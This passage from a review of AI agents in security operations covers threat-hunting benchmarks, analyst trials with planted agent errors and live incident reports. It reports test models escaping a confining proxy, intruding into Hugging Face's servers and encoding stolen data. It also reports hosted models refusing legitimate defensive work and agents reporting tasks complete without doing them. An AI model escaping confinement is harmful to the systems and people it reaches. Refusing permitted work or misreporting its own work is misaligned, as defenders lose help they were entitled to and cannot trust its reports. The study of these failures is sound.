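
The order of these four is unreliable. When the researchers ran the GPT-5.6 models again later in July, Terra fell to 77.9% and Sol to 78.8%. Each drop is more than twice the gap between first and fourth place. The researchers' account had passed an OpenAI verification check between the two runs, but they do not attribute the drops to the check, since OpenAI's service may have changed in other ways too.

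### What extra spending buys

Each question had a spending limit, usually $2.10, which covered model fees and paid lookups but not the cost of running Splunk or an analyst's time. The agents did not know the limit, and an agent that exceeded it failed the question. Limits like this matter to a SOC with hundreds of leads to check. In Simbian's tests, a single run of Opus 4.6 cost $17.98, according to Black Hat MEA. Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.19 and found about a third as many events.

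To find out whether spending more helps attackers and defenders equally, Kassianik and colleagues also ran the models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges in which an agent attacks a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. After the runs, they calculated a second score that counted every task costing more than $0.80 as a failure. The difference between the two scores shows how much the spending above that limit improved the results.

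| Model | Attack tasks solved: $0.80 limit | Attack tasks solved: full limit | Investigation points: $0.80 limit | Investigation points: full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Two of the three models gained much more on the attack tasks. The researchers say this is because an attacking agent can use extra money to recover from false starts and try something else, while an investigating agent often spends it on more searches after missing the record field that mattered. According to Jacobs, an attacker also knows when an attack has worked, for example by gaining full control of a machine, whereas a defender gets no signal that the search is complete.

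The evidence for this difference is weaker than the table suggests. Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of the investigation points for under $0.80 a question, so it had little left to gain. GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation than on attack. The best support comes from DeepSeek v4 Flash, which had 27 points left to gain and gained none. In a separate run, the researchers doubled its spending limit to $4.20. It made 4,938 tool calls instead of 4,450, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A cap on the number of messages cut off 14 of the 93 attempts in this run, which may have held the score down.

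Models that searched more did not always score higher. Opus 4.8 scored highest with 603 tool calls, about a seventh as many as DeepSeek v4 Flash made under the same spending limit.

### How much the models could answer without the logs

BOTS v1 has been public for years, so its questions and answers may be in the models' training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. A contaminated model can answer correctly from memory and appear to have investigated.

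To check for this, Kassianik and colleagues took away every tool, including Splunk, and asked the models the questions again. In one version the models still received the official answers to earlier questions, and in the other they received only the question.

| Model | No tools, question alone | No tools, with earlier answers | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
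| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 earned half of the points without seeing any log records. The middle column is a fairer baseline for the agents with tools, because they also had the earlier answers. Compared with that baseline, access to the logs and other tools raised Opus 4.8's score by 19 percentage points, from 74.8% to 93.9%, and Claude Fable 5's by more than 68. Fable 5's result is therefore better evidence that a model can investigate, even though Opus 4.8's total was higher.

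The control cannot show whether a model memorized the answers or guessed them from clues in the question. A low score is also ambiguous, because a cautious model may decline to answer without evidence even if its training data included the solution. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with contamination but do not show how it happened. They recommend this kind of control for every public test of SOC work, along with reworded questions or unpublished incidents.

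### Tests of single parts of a hunt

Several other benchmarks cover parts of the same work. According to Kassianik and colleagues, ExCyTIn-Bench (2025) takes its questions from security logs linked by a graph. In the hunt for stolen administrator passwords, for example, such a graph would connect Okafor's account to the finance laptop, and the laptop to the email attachment. A question could name the account and ask for the attachment. Answers are easy to check because they are already in the graph, and longer paths make harder questions. The agent still has to search for each link, but it knows from the question that a path exists and where to start.

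SIABench (2026) starts with alert triage and continues to longer analyses of malware, phishing, logs and other evidence, so it covers more of an analyst's job than hunting does. CTI-REALM (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn threat intelligence into detection rules, a task that can follow a successful hunt. According to *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), CTI-REALM's source material includes both structured data and ordinary text. A good score on CTI-REALM would show that an agent can write a rule for an attack someone has described, but it would be little evidence that the agent can find an attack nobody has noticed.

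The CyberTeam benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), tests whether models do better when they have a procedure to follow. It divides threat hunting into 30 tasks, from identifying the attacker to responding to the incident, and orders them by their dependencies. It also gives the model nine modules, each for a particular kind of operation. Models that followed this workflow did better than models that reasoned freely.

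However, Amouyal and colleagues showed that agents found significantly more than playbooks, in which a program ran a fixed sequence of searches for each type of alert and a language model only wrote the report. Together, the two studies suggest that models benefit from a planned order of work, provided that they can still choose the next search after seeing the last result.

### From one alert to the whole attack

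*LEGION*, published in November 2026, falls between an open hunt and a list of questions. Amouyal and colleagues at Legion Security simulated a healthcare business with more than 300 employees and about 600,000 logged events. They inserted attacks from a library of 74 scenarios and added harmless behaviour that looks suspicious, such as late-night work, logins by travelling employees, large file transfers and clusters of failed logins.

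The agent starts with a brief alert, such as a notice that one employee has received a suspicious email. It has to work out what happened and list the network addresses, web domains, links and email addresses that the attacker used. The main tests used GPT-5.5 with up to 20 model calls per investigation. The researchers tried five ways of organising the work, including a team of specialist agents under a coordinator and an agent that revised its report after criticism from another model.

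All five found most of the attacker's addresses and other identifiers. Their reports contained 82–88% of them, depending on the arrangement, but only 61–72% of the identifiers they listed were correct. If a defender blocked everything on such a list, about a third of the blocked items would be harmless. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that agents with this precision would be difficult to use without supervision. They are still working on a comparison with human analysts, so it is unclear how much better a person would do.

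In smaller tests of other models, precision varied more than recall. With the simplest arrangement, precision was 75% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents had the most trouble with attacks that never produced a sharp anomaly. In one scenario, a fraudster diverts invoice payments through ordinary-looking emails spread over weeks. Agents reached 38–75% of the expected conclusions. In another, an employee about to resign uses valid credentials to download large numbers of files, and agents reached 52–72%. They often noticed the first suspicious event but did not trace what followed. Automatic rules are likely to miss these cases too.

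### Why the scores are so far apart

The following results come from different models, so the table cannot rank them. It shows how much the tasks differ.

| Test | What the agent starts with | What it has to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chona and colleagues, April 2026 | Up to 135,000 records and a threat briefing | The time of every malicious event | Best model found 3.8% |
| Amouyal and colleagues, November 2026 | An alert about one suspicious event | A report with the attacker's addresses and other identifiers | 82–88% found; 61–72% of those listed were correct |
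| Kassianik and colleagues, July 2026 | A question, often with earlier answers | One answer | Best model earned 93.9% of points |

Giving an agent a specific question removes much of the work of hunting. An agent asked "Which address did the attacker use?" already knows that there was an attack and that the logs contain an address worth finding. Some tests also supply the possible answers. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises an earlier suite, CyberSOCEval, for reducing much of an analyst's work to multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without extracting any evidence from raw logs.

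Alerts help in a similar way. *SecRespond* (2026) gave agents copies of ten cloud machines that attackers had broken into and asked them to investigate and repair the damage. The agents could identify problems that alerts had exposed but struggled to search the disk on their own initiative, which is the part of the task closest to threat hunting.

The number of answers a task requires matters as much as the starting point. An agent can name the account an intruder used by understanding only one of the intruder's logins, but *Cyber Defense Benchmark* requires it to flag every one. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) shows that exhaustive lists are hard to produce even when the search area is small. Three models had to list the malicious files, registry keys and network addresses in the raw log of a program that had run in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. They found only 25–31% of the 1,472 labelled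 items, and 51–78% of what they listed was correct.

Tests also differ in what they count as finding an attack event. *LEGION* reports that agents found 89–97% of attack events, but it counts an event as found if it came up during the investigation. *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, where the figure was 3.8%, requires the agent to recognise the event as malicious and submit its time. An agent that sees an intruder's login without recognising it would therefore get credit only in *LEGION*.

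Recorded attacks can also contain the answers to the test. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) uses attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests for individual ATT&CK techniques. The command that starts a test may contain the technique's ATT&CK number. A model asked to name the technique could copy that number, so the researchers replaced the numbers with placeholders. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* uses random machine names for a similar reason, although a model might still recognise a distinctive series of commands from a public recording.

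The labels may be wrong or incomplete. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* derives its labels from Sigma rules, which do not exist for many ATT&CK patterns. An agent may get no credit for finding a malicious event that no rule covers, and may lose credit for correctly ignoring a harmless event that a rule matches. Such labels also favour rule-based detection, which hunting is supposed to supplement, because running the original rules on the logs would presumably produce a near-perfect score.

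In the sandbox test, simple rules found all 1,472 labelled items but also flagged many harmless ones. The more permissive set listed 15,019 harmless items, giving it a precision of 9%, and the stricter set reached only 41%.

### Which models the scores describe

The newest models in these tests are Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. None of the tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The 3.8% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and newer models may do much better on the same task. The high BOTS v1 scores don't show whether they do, because that task is much easier.

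Antipov (2026) describes a more recent comparison, the Sec-ACE test from the network equipment company Cisco, in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, a Russian news report of 4 December. According to the report, GPT-6 was better at breaking into systems and Claude was better suited to defence. Such a ranking can help a defender choose between models, but even the top-ranked model may miss most of an attack.

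### What recordings leave out

Every recording in these tests contains an attack, so an agent that always reported an intruder would always be right that one was there. Most hunts on a live network may find nothing, and a useful agent has to be able to conclude that. The recordings are also small. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* has at most 135,000 records per search, while a large company's SIEM can take in billions of events a day, which would make the base-rate problem much worse. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events in *LEGION*, precision fell only from 69% to 65%, but even the larger set has far fewer events than a large company's SIEM.

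The attackers in a recording cannot react. A live intruder who notices a search might delete logs, switch to another account or leave text designed to mislead the agent. Recordings also contain only attacks that somebody knew how to carry out and label, so, like ATT&CK, they cannot include methods that no defender has discovered.

In other ways a recording may be harder than real work. An agent on a live network could look up the backup schedule or ask Okafor about a strange login. Replacing the names of users and machines may also remove clues that a human hunter would use, such as a name that shows an account belongs to the backup system.

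An agent's score on one set of logs may not hold when the logs change. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from threat reports and tested agents under seven conditions that differed in which logs were available. The agents had to cite specific records as evidence for each of the attacker's actions. When they could use only endpoint records, which come from individual computers, the share of actions they covered fell by 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions they had covered with the full logs no longer had enough cited evidence, even though the remaining records still contained it. The agents must have covered other actions they had previously missed, which kept the overall share nearly the same.

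This instability matters for access control as well as for log collection. A gateway that let an agent read only endpoint records would create much the same condition. A defender who compared average scores before and after the restriction might conclude that it had done almost no harm, even though the agent now missed evidence it had previously found.

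## Studies of analysts who work with AI

Organisations that use an imperfect AI agent usually count on an analyst to catch its mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how often analysts do so when they check emails that employees have reported as suspicious. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. However, analysts who used the agent raised far fewer false alarms.

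Nearly all research on analysts and AI concerns triage or report writing, so it bears on threat hunting only indirectly.

### Early trials of Security Copilot

In a randomised trial, people are assigned by chance to work with or without the AI, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. Microsoft has run several such trials on Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security and IT staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 security professionals that winter. The test system contained two staged attacks, a ransomware attack and an email fraud. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the course of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

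Professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions, against 9.07 for those without it, and worked about 23% faster. Novices improved much more in accuracy (35%) and about as much in speed (26%). The speed figures are estimates for work of equal accuracy, because many novices without Copilot seem to have given up and guessed, which shortened their times. Professionals were 26% slower with Copilot on the questions about the right response. These questions took little time to answer, and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

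The models behind these results are now about three years old, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest, but the novices' own estimates of the time they saved are still useful. They thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only 5 minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the novices may have been estimating how long equally good work would have taken them without Copilot. Even so, a SOC that asks its analysts how much time an AI tool saves could get an answer several times too high.

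Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts in their summaries, compared with 4.67 without it. The summaries are harder to judge because the language model that scored them was not instructed to look for unsupported claims, so a summary could score well and still contain false statements.

Kramer and colleagues examined that problem in experiments with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together could be more readable and consistent, and took the analysts less effort. This supports keeping a person involved in report writing, although a readable, consistent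 summary can still contain an error.

Microsoft also tested Copilot on IT administrators, who manage computers and accounts rather than investigate attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports a 34.5% gain in accuracy, and its estimates suggest that less experienced workers may benefit more.

### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono's phishing trial is more recent and tested an agent that gives verdicts. In the trial, 167 analysts from outside Microsoft each had a queue of 25 emails to judge. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw a verdict on each email from Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, with a short explanation. A third received the emails in the agent's order, suspected ones first, but did not know an agent had sorted them.

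The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes to see how analysts would react. In each queue, the agent appeared to have cleared one malicious email and flagged one harmless one, with a plausible explanation for each. This lowered the agent's recall and precision to 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples of real email.

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute, a figure that is partly calculated. During the trial, the analysts read all 25 emails, and those with the agent were not significantly faster overall. But the commercial product closes any email the agent considers harmless, so no analyst reads it. Bono therefore calculated how productive the analysts would have been if they had read only the flagged emails and the agent had made no mistakes. With the planted mistakes and a higher share of malicious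 email, the gain fell to 3.1 times. The third group's results suggest that about 83% of the gain came from leaving cleared emails unread, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Microsoft (2026) nevertheless said in a blog post that the trial's finding of a 77% gain in accuracy came from "independent" studies.

### What analysts did with a wrong verdict

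With the planted mistakes, readers can compare how analysts treated correct and incorrect verdicts. The right-hand column gives results for analysts who judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict.

| The agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Recognised the threat | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
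| Harmless, correctly | Cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the top two rows could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that analysts simply accepted the agent's verdict when it flagged an email. The differences in the bottom two rows are statistically significant. Analysts trusted the agent when it called an email harmless, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

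This trust was fairly reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, and paid them for speed as well as accuracy. An analyst with little time had good reason to accept such a verdict. The same reasoning would apply to a better agent, so analysts might catch an even smaller share of its rare mistakes.

Suppose employees report 100 malicious emails, and the agent flags 80 and clears 20. If analysts behave as they did in the trial, they will find about

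- 82 threats without the agent (80 × 82% + 20 × 83%);
- 81 threats with the agent, if they read every email (80 × 88% + 20 × 54%);
- 70 threats with the agent, if they read only the flagged emails (80 × 88%).

An agent this accurate would therefore save analysts effort on harmless emails but not help them find more threats. Bono found no statistically significant difference in recall between analysts without the agent and those who read only flagged emails, so the drop to 70 may be due to chance.

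Bono argues that analysts gain little from reading cleared emails, because they usually agree with the agent. But they would still find 11 of the 20 threats the agent missed. If about 12% of emails were malicious, as in Microsoft's live sample, they would have to read roughly 740 cleared emails to find those 11. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful phishing email could do. Reading a random sample would take less time and would at least let analysts estimate how many threats the agent was clearing.

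How a model phrases its answer also affects whether people accept it. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with 58 people who were not professional analysts. Of these, 34 judged emails and 24 looked for intrusions in network data, partly alone and partly with a language model. With the model's help, people raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer intrusions in the network data. However, they accepted its suggestions more readily when they were worded confidently, whether or not they were right. Each person judged only six emails or four samples of network data, and the models were Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence that this tendency exists than of how strong it is today.

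### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Trials can isolate the effect of AI, but they take analysts away from their normal work. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) instead examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. More than half of the analysts did first-line triage. All were volunteers, and a small number of them sent most of the queries.

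In most queries, analysts asked for help understanding technical records, such as commands, or improving written text. For example, an analyst might paste in an unfamiliar line of code from an alert and ask for an explanation. Conversations usually ended after one to three exchanges.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts used GPT-4 to understand evidence and made important decisions themselves. The analysts had little opportunity to delegate those decisions, because GPT-4 rarely had enough information to assess a whole case. It could not search the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data.

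An explanation from GPT-4 can also lead an analyst to a decision, even if the analyst never asked for a verdict. If GPT-4 wrongly describes a malicious command as a routine software update, the analyst may close the alert. The study examined what analysts asked but not whether the answers were right, so it cannot show how often this happened.

### An agent inside a university's SOC

An agent that can search the SOC's own records has more influence over the decision. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built such an agent and watched analysts use it (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). Two doctoral students on the team worked as analysts in a large university's SOC during 14 months of fieldwork funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. They designed the agent around the work they saw there. Given an alert, the agent looks up the suspicious address, finds which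 computer contacted that address and who owns the computer, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read records but not change them.

Six other analysts used the agent on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, although three of them handled 100 of the alerts. Banstola and colleagues compared each of the agent's drafts with the report the analyst filed. Analysts used some or all of the agent's text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%.

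Most of the disagreements arose because the agent was more suspicious than the analysts. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. In 15 of the 26, someone had connected to a common web tunnelling service, which lets outsiders reach a computer on a private network. Such a connection looks suspicious on its own, but the analysts knew that students often set up these tunnels on their own devices. The agent also called seven alerts malicious that analysts closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the other six matters of judgement.

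The analysts also wanted to verify the evidence. At first the agent reported its lookups as text, and analysts brought it only three alerts in more than four weeks. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. An ordinary program captures these screenshots, so the language model cannot invent them. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent for about 48% of the SOC's alerts. One analyst asked where a suspicious web domain in a draft had come from and found that the model had made it up.

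Banstola and colleagues think these observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, but their figures for benign verdicts don't rule it out. The agent called 38 alerts benign, and the published counts imply that analysts closed all 38 as benign. The agent may have been right every time, but nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict missed far more threats than analysts who saw no verdict. Screenshots are of limited help in catching such errors because they don't show the evidence the agent overlooked.

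The conditions also favoured careful checking. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, who chose which alerts to bring to the agent and knew it was an experiment. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if a SOC officially adopted such a tool.

The three main users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. One took a median of 7.6 minutes per alert with the agent and estimated 15 minutes for a usual alert without it. Another took 20.6 minutes with the agent and had estimated 8 minutes for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one without it. The times with the agent are too long because they include interruptions, but nobody timed the analysts without it. These estimates are weak evidence, since the novices in the Copilot trial overestimated their savings about sevenfold.

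### Evidence on hunting

None of these trials tested threat hunting. Participants in the Copilot trials knew that an attack had taken place and answered prepared questions about it. Edelman and colleagues asked whether Copilot would be as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out", which is much of a hunter's job. They thought one of their tasks offered some evidence that it would, but expected smaller gains in real work.

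Most of the direct evidence on hunting is about writing queries. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Many liked using a language model to translate a question into the SIEM's query language. Some found that tools built into the SIEM did this well, while others said general chatbots often produced incorrect queries.

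One chief information security officer liked being able to search the SIEM without technical knowledge. But someone who cannot read a query will not notice if it searches the wrong table.

Hahn and colleagues spent six months with the security staff of a multinational company. They worked with 18 participants to develop AI tools for building queries, listing the company's machines and finding the causes of incidents. The staff were sceptical at first but kept using the tools. This suggests they found the tools useful, but it does not show that the queries found more intruders.

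The phishing trial may be relevant to more autonomous hunting, because an agent that wrongly drops a lead makes much the same mistake as one that clears a malicious email. A hunter would probably find the mistake harder to correct, since the analysts in the trial had the whole email in front of them and a hunter may not see all the evidence behind a dropped lead.

### What practitioners fear and check

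Interviews can show why analysts stop checking, though they can't measure how often these mistakes happen. Thurner and colleagues asked their participants to rate five risks of language models, and almost all rated over-reliance highest. One participant described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". The interviewers had put over-reliance on the list themselves, which may have made it more prominent.

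A few participants admitted that they did not always verify the model's output. A SOC manager said this habit could start when people find that the model works well and skip one review because it is easier. They then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it. Participants also blamed time pressure, exhaustion and explanations that sound logical but are wrong. Some thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, but others considered the models most useful to junior staff.

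Many participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This would reduce missed attacks but bring back some of the workload the AI was supposed to remove.

Participants also feared that analysts would lose their skills. One compared the problem to people who can no longer read a paper map. Tariq and colleagues, however, found signs that people did better alone after working with the model. They measured this within a single short session. Near the end of the university study, one analyst said of the agent, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which shows a strong habit but not a loss of ability. None of these studies tested how well analysts worked alone before and after months of using AI.

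In some SOCs, experienced colleagues review the model's output and compare it with the evidence by hand. One analyst described a rule that at least two people must approve a new playbook. Other analysts suggested using a second model to check the first one's output for mistakes.

Practitioners disagree about how much the AI should do without approval. One analyst considered automatic responses too risky. Another preferred to let the AI lock a suspicious account immediately, because an administrator could unlock it the next day, while a delay might help an attacker. A company with more than 150,000 employees already uses a language model to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places in less time than it takes to travel between them.

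Many participants want the model to have more information about their organisation before they delegate more to it. One manager's model repeatedly flagged large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft, although they were scheduled backups. Nearly all participants mentioned retrieval, which would give the model this information, but only one had used it.

Many analysts also want the model to give reasons and sources, but these may help less than they expect. One engineer warned that a model can reason persuasively and still be wrong. Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts made little use of a tool that explained its output, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

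Practitioners elsewhere have similar concerns. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from three Reddit cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. According to Banstola and colleagues, research on Reddit discussions and separate interviews with 28 professionals at 26 organisations found substantial use of language models, along with worries about reliability, data leaks and a lack of guidance from employers.

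Almost all the participants in Thurner and colleagues' study thought that running models on the organisation's own computers would largely prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOCs. Keeping a model in-house also does not limit what it can read. One participant, whose job was to test defences by attacking them, had found a misconfigured Copilot that gave access to every employee's salary.

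## Reports from defenders' live operations

In July 2026, an AI system at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected signs of an intruder in the company's servers. Other AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done, which took hours instead of days. The telecom operator Orange uses AI agents to monitor the core of its 5G network, and their designer reports that they cut detection and response times by about 40%.

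Unlike the tests on recorded attacks, these accounts come from working networks, but the people who built or ran the systems wrote them and chose to publish them. A company whose agent missed an intruder may prefer to keep quiet, or may not know, so a few published successes cannot show how often such agents succeed. Neither organisation had a second team handle the same incidents without AI.

### How Hugging Face noticed the intruder

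Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that uses a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in security telemetry. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. This was closer to triage than to threat hunting, because nobody had set out to test a hypothesis. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the intruders were OpenAI models under test that had got past a network proxy meant to confine them.

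The system was slower to bring in a person. Eleven days after the original disclosure, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Two summaries of it report that the system rated the threat too low, but they differ on whether it linked the signals. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that an AI agent linked them but misjudged how serious they were, so the on-call staff were not alerted. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the system never linked them while the attack was running. ZenML's version fits the original disclosure better.

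The timing made this mistake worse. According to the daily counts in noze, about two thirds of the intruder's recorded actions fell on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, when a company depends on its alerts to reach people at home. A lower threshold for waking someone would have helped here, but whether it is worthwhile in general depends on how many alerts that look equally severe turn out to be harmless.

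The original disclosure reported that AI detected the attack but did not mention that the alert failed to reach the people who could stop it. About alerting, it said only that a serious signal would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Rebuilding the timeline

After detecting an intruder, defenders must find out what the intruder touched to know which passwords to replace and which customers to warn. Hugging Face gave this job to analysis agents. The agents put the recorded events in order, extracted clues that could identify the same intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys.

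The agents had unusually good evidence. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the longer account's explanation of where it came from. While shutting down the attack, the defenders recovered some of the intruder's logs from an outside machine it had used as a base. They matched these logs with records from Hugging Face's platform and counted about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

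The work was much easier than a typical hunt because the agents had the intruder's own recovered log, which few defenders will ever have. They could start from the actions it recorded and look for matching traces on the platform, instead of picking a few malicious events out of millions of harmless ones.

The analysis was difficult because the intruder had taken many actions, most of which failed, and had tried to hide data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the passwords and keys that the team eventually recovered, because the rest were encoded. A language model helped the team work out the encoding and find the key to it. The team could easily check this result because a wrong key produces gibberish. Deciding whether an action caused real damage or served as a decoy takes more judgement, and noze gave no error rate for that part of the analysis.

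Hugging Face estimated that agents did in hours what would usually take days, but nobody analysed the same log by hand for comparison. The estimate also seems to describe a first reconstruction. When the company published its disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it did not know which model had carried out the attack.

According to the later account, the intruder opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test the OpenAI models were taking, and also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face had hired outside forensic specialists, but noze noted that no independent investigation had confirmed the findings. As with a hunt that finds nothing, the conclusion that the intruder opened nothing else depends on how complete the surviving records are.

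### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with hosted models, which run on their providers' computers. The analysts had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face's later account that the models "refused a large part of that work".

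The defenders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and the model did the analysis that the hosted models had refused.

A hosted model may refuse a request because its training taught it to decline requests that look harmful, or because a separate program called a classifier blocks the request. Anthropic had strengthened its classifiers shortly before the attack. In a 30 June statement quoted by The Stack, the company said it had deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. It added that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier", a standard that a log full of attack commands was unlikely to meet.

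A defender asking what a malicious script does and an attacker asking whether it works may send the provider almost the same text. A classifier that allowed the defender's request because of its wording would often allow the attacker's too.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. It used 2,390 requests from authorized defenders in a US competition where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

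Refusals depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Tightening a system's security settings | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Log analysis is the closest of these tasks to threat hunting, so the lack of refusals there is encouraging. But a hunt that begins in logs can lead to a suspicious program, and the defender may then ask the model to explain what that program does.

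The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The words were only part of the cause. Campbell and colleagues trained a classifier to predict refusals. When given a numerical representation of each request's meaning, it ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. When given only the attack-related words and any claim of permission, it did so about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A defender who only swaps one word for another may therefore still get a refusal.

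The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of permission, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote the authorised requests without these signs, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make them falsely.

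The study's most striking result is that the models refused half of the requests that contained both attack-related words and a claim of permission. This is also its weakest result, because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

The method also overcounts refusals. A program identified them by looking for set phrases, including "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer about a dangerous tool. When three of the researchers read a sample of 200 answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. This error may also inflate the difference between requests with and without attack-related words, because helpful answers about attacks are more likely to include warnings.

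The rates are therefore a poor guide to today's models, although Hugging Face's experience shows that the problem persists. Refusals could be a worse problem for agents. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report its task as complete. In a hunt, an agent could report no findings without ever having examined the suspicious program.

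One possible remedy is verified access, in which the provider checks a customer's identity in advance and relaxes some safeguards for that account. The model then does not have to judge a claim that anyone could type. There is little evidence yet on how well this works, and the lower BOTS v1 scores that Kassianik and colleagues recorded after passing OpenAI's verification check do not settle the question. Verified accounts would also attract thieves, who would get the relaxed safeguards too.

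### Choosing between hosted and self-run models

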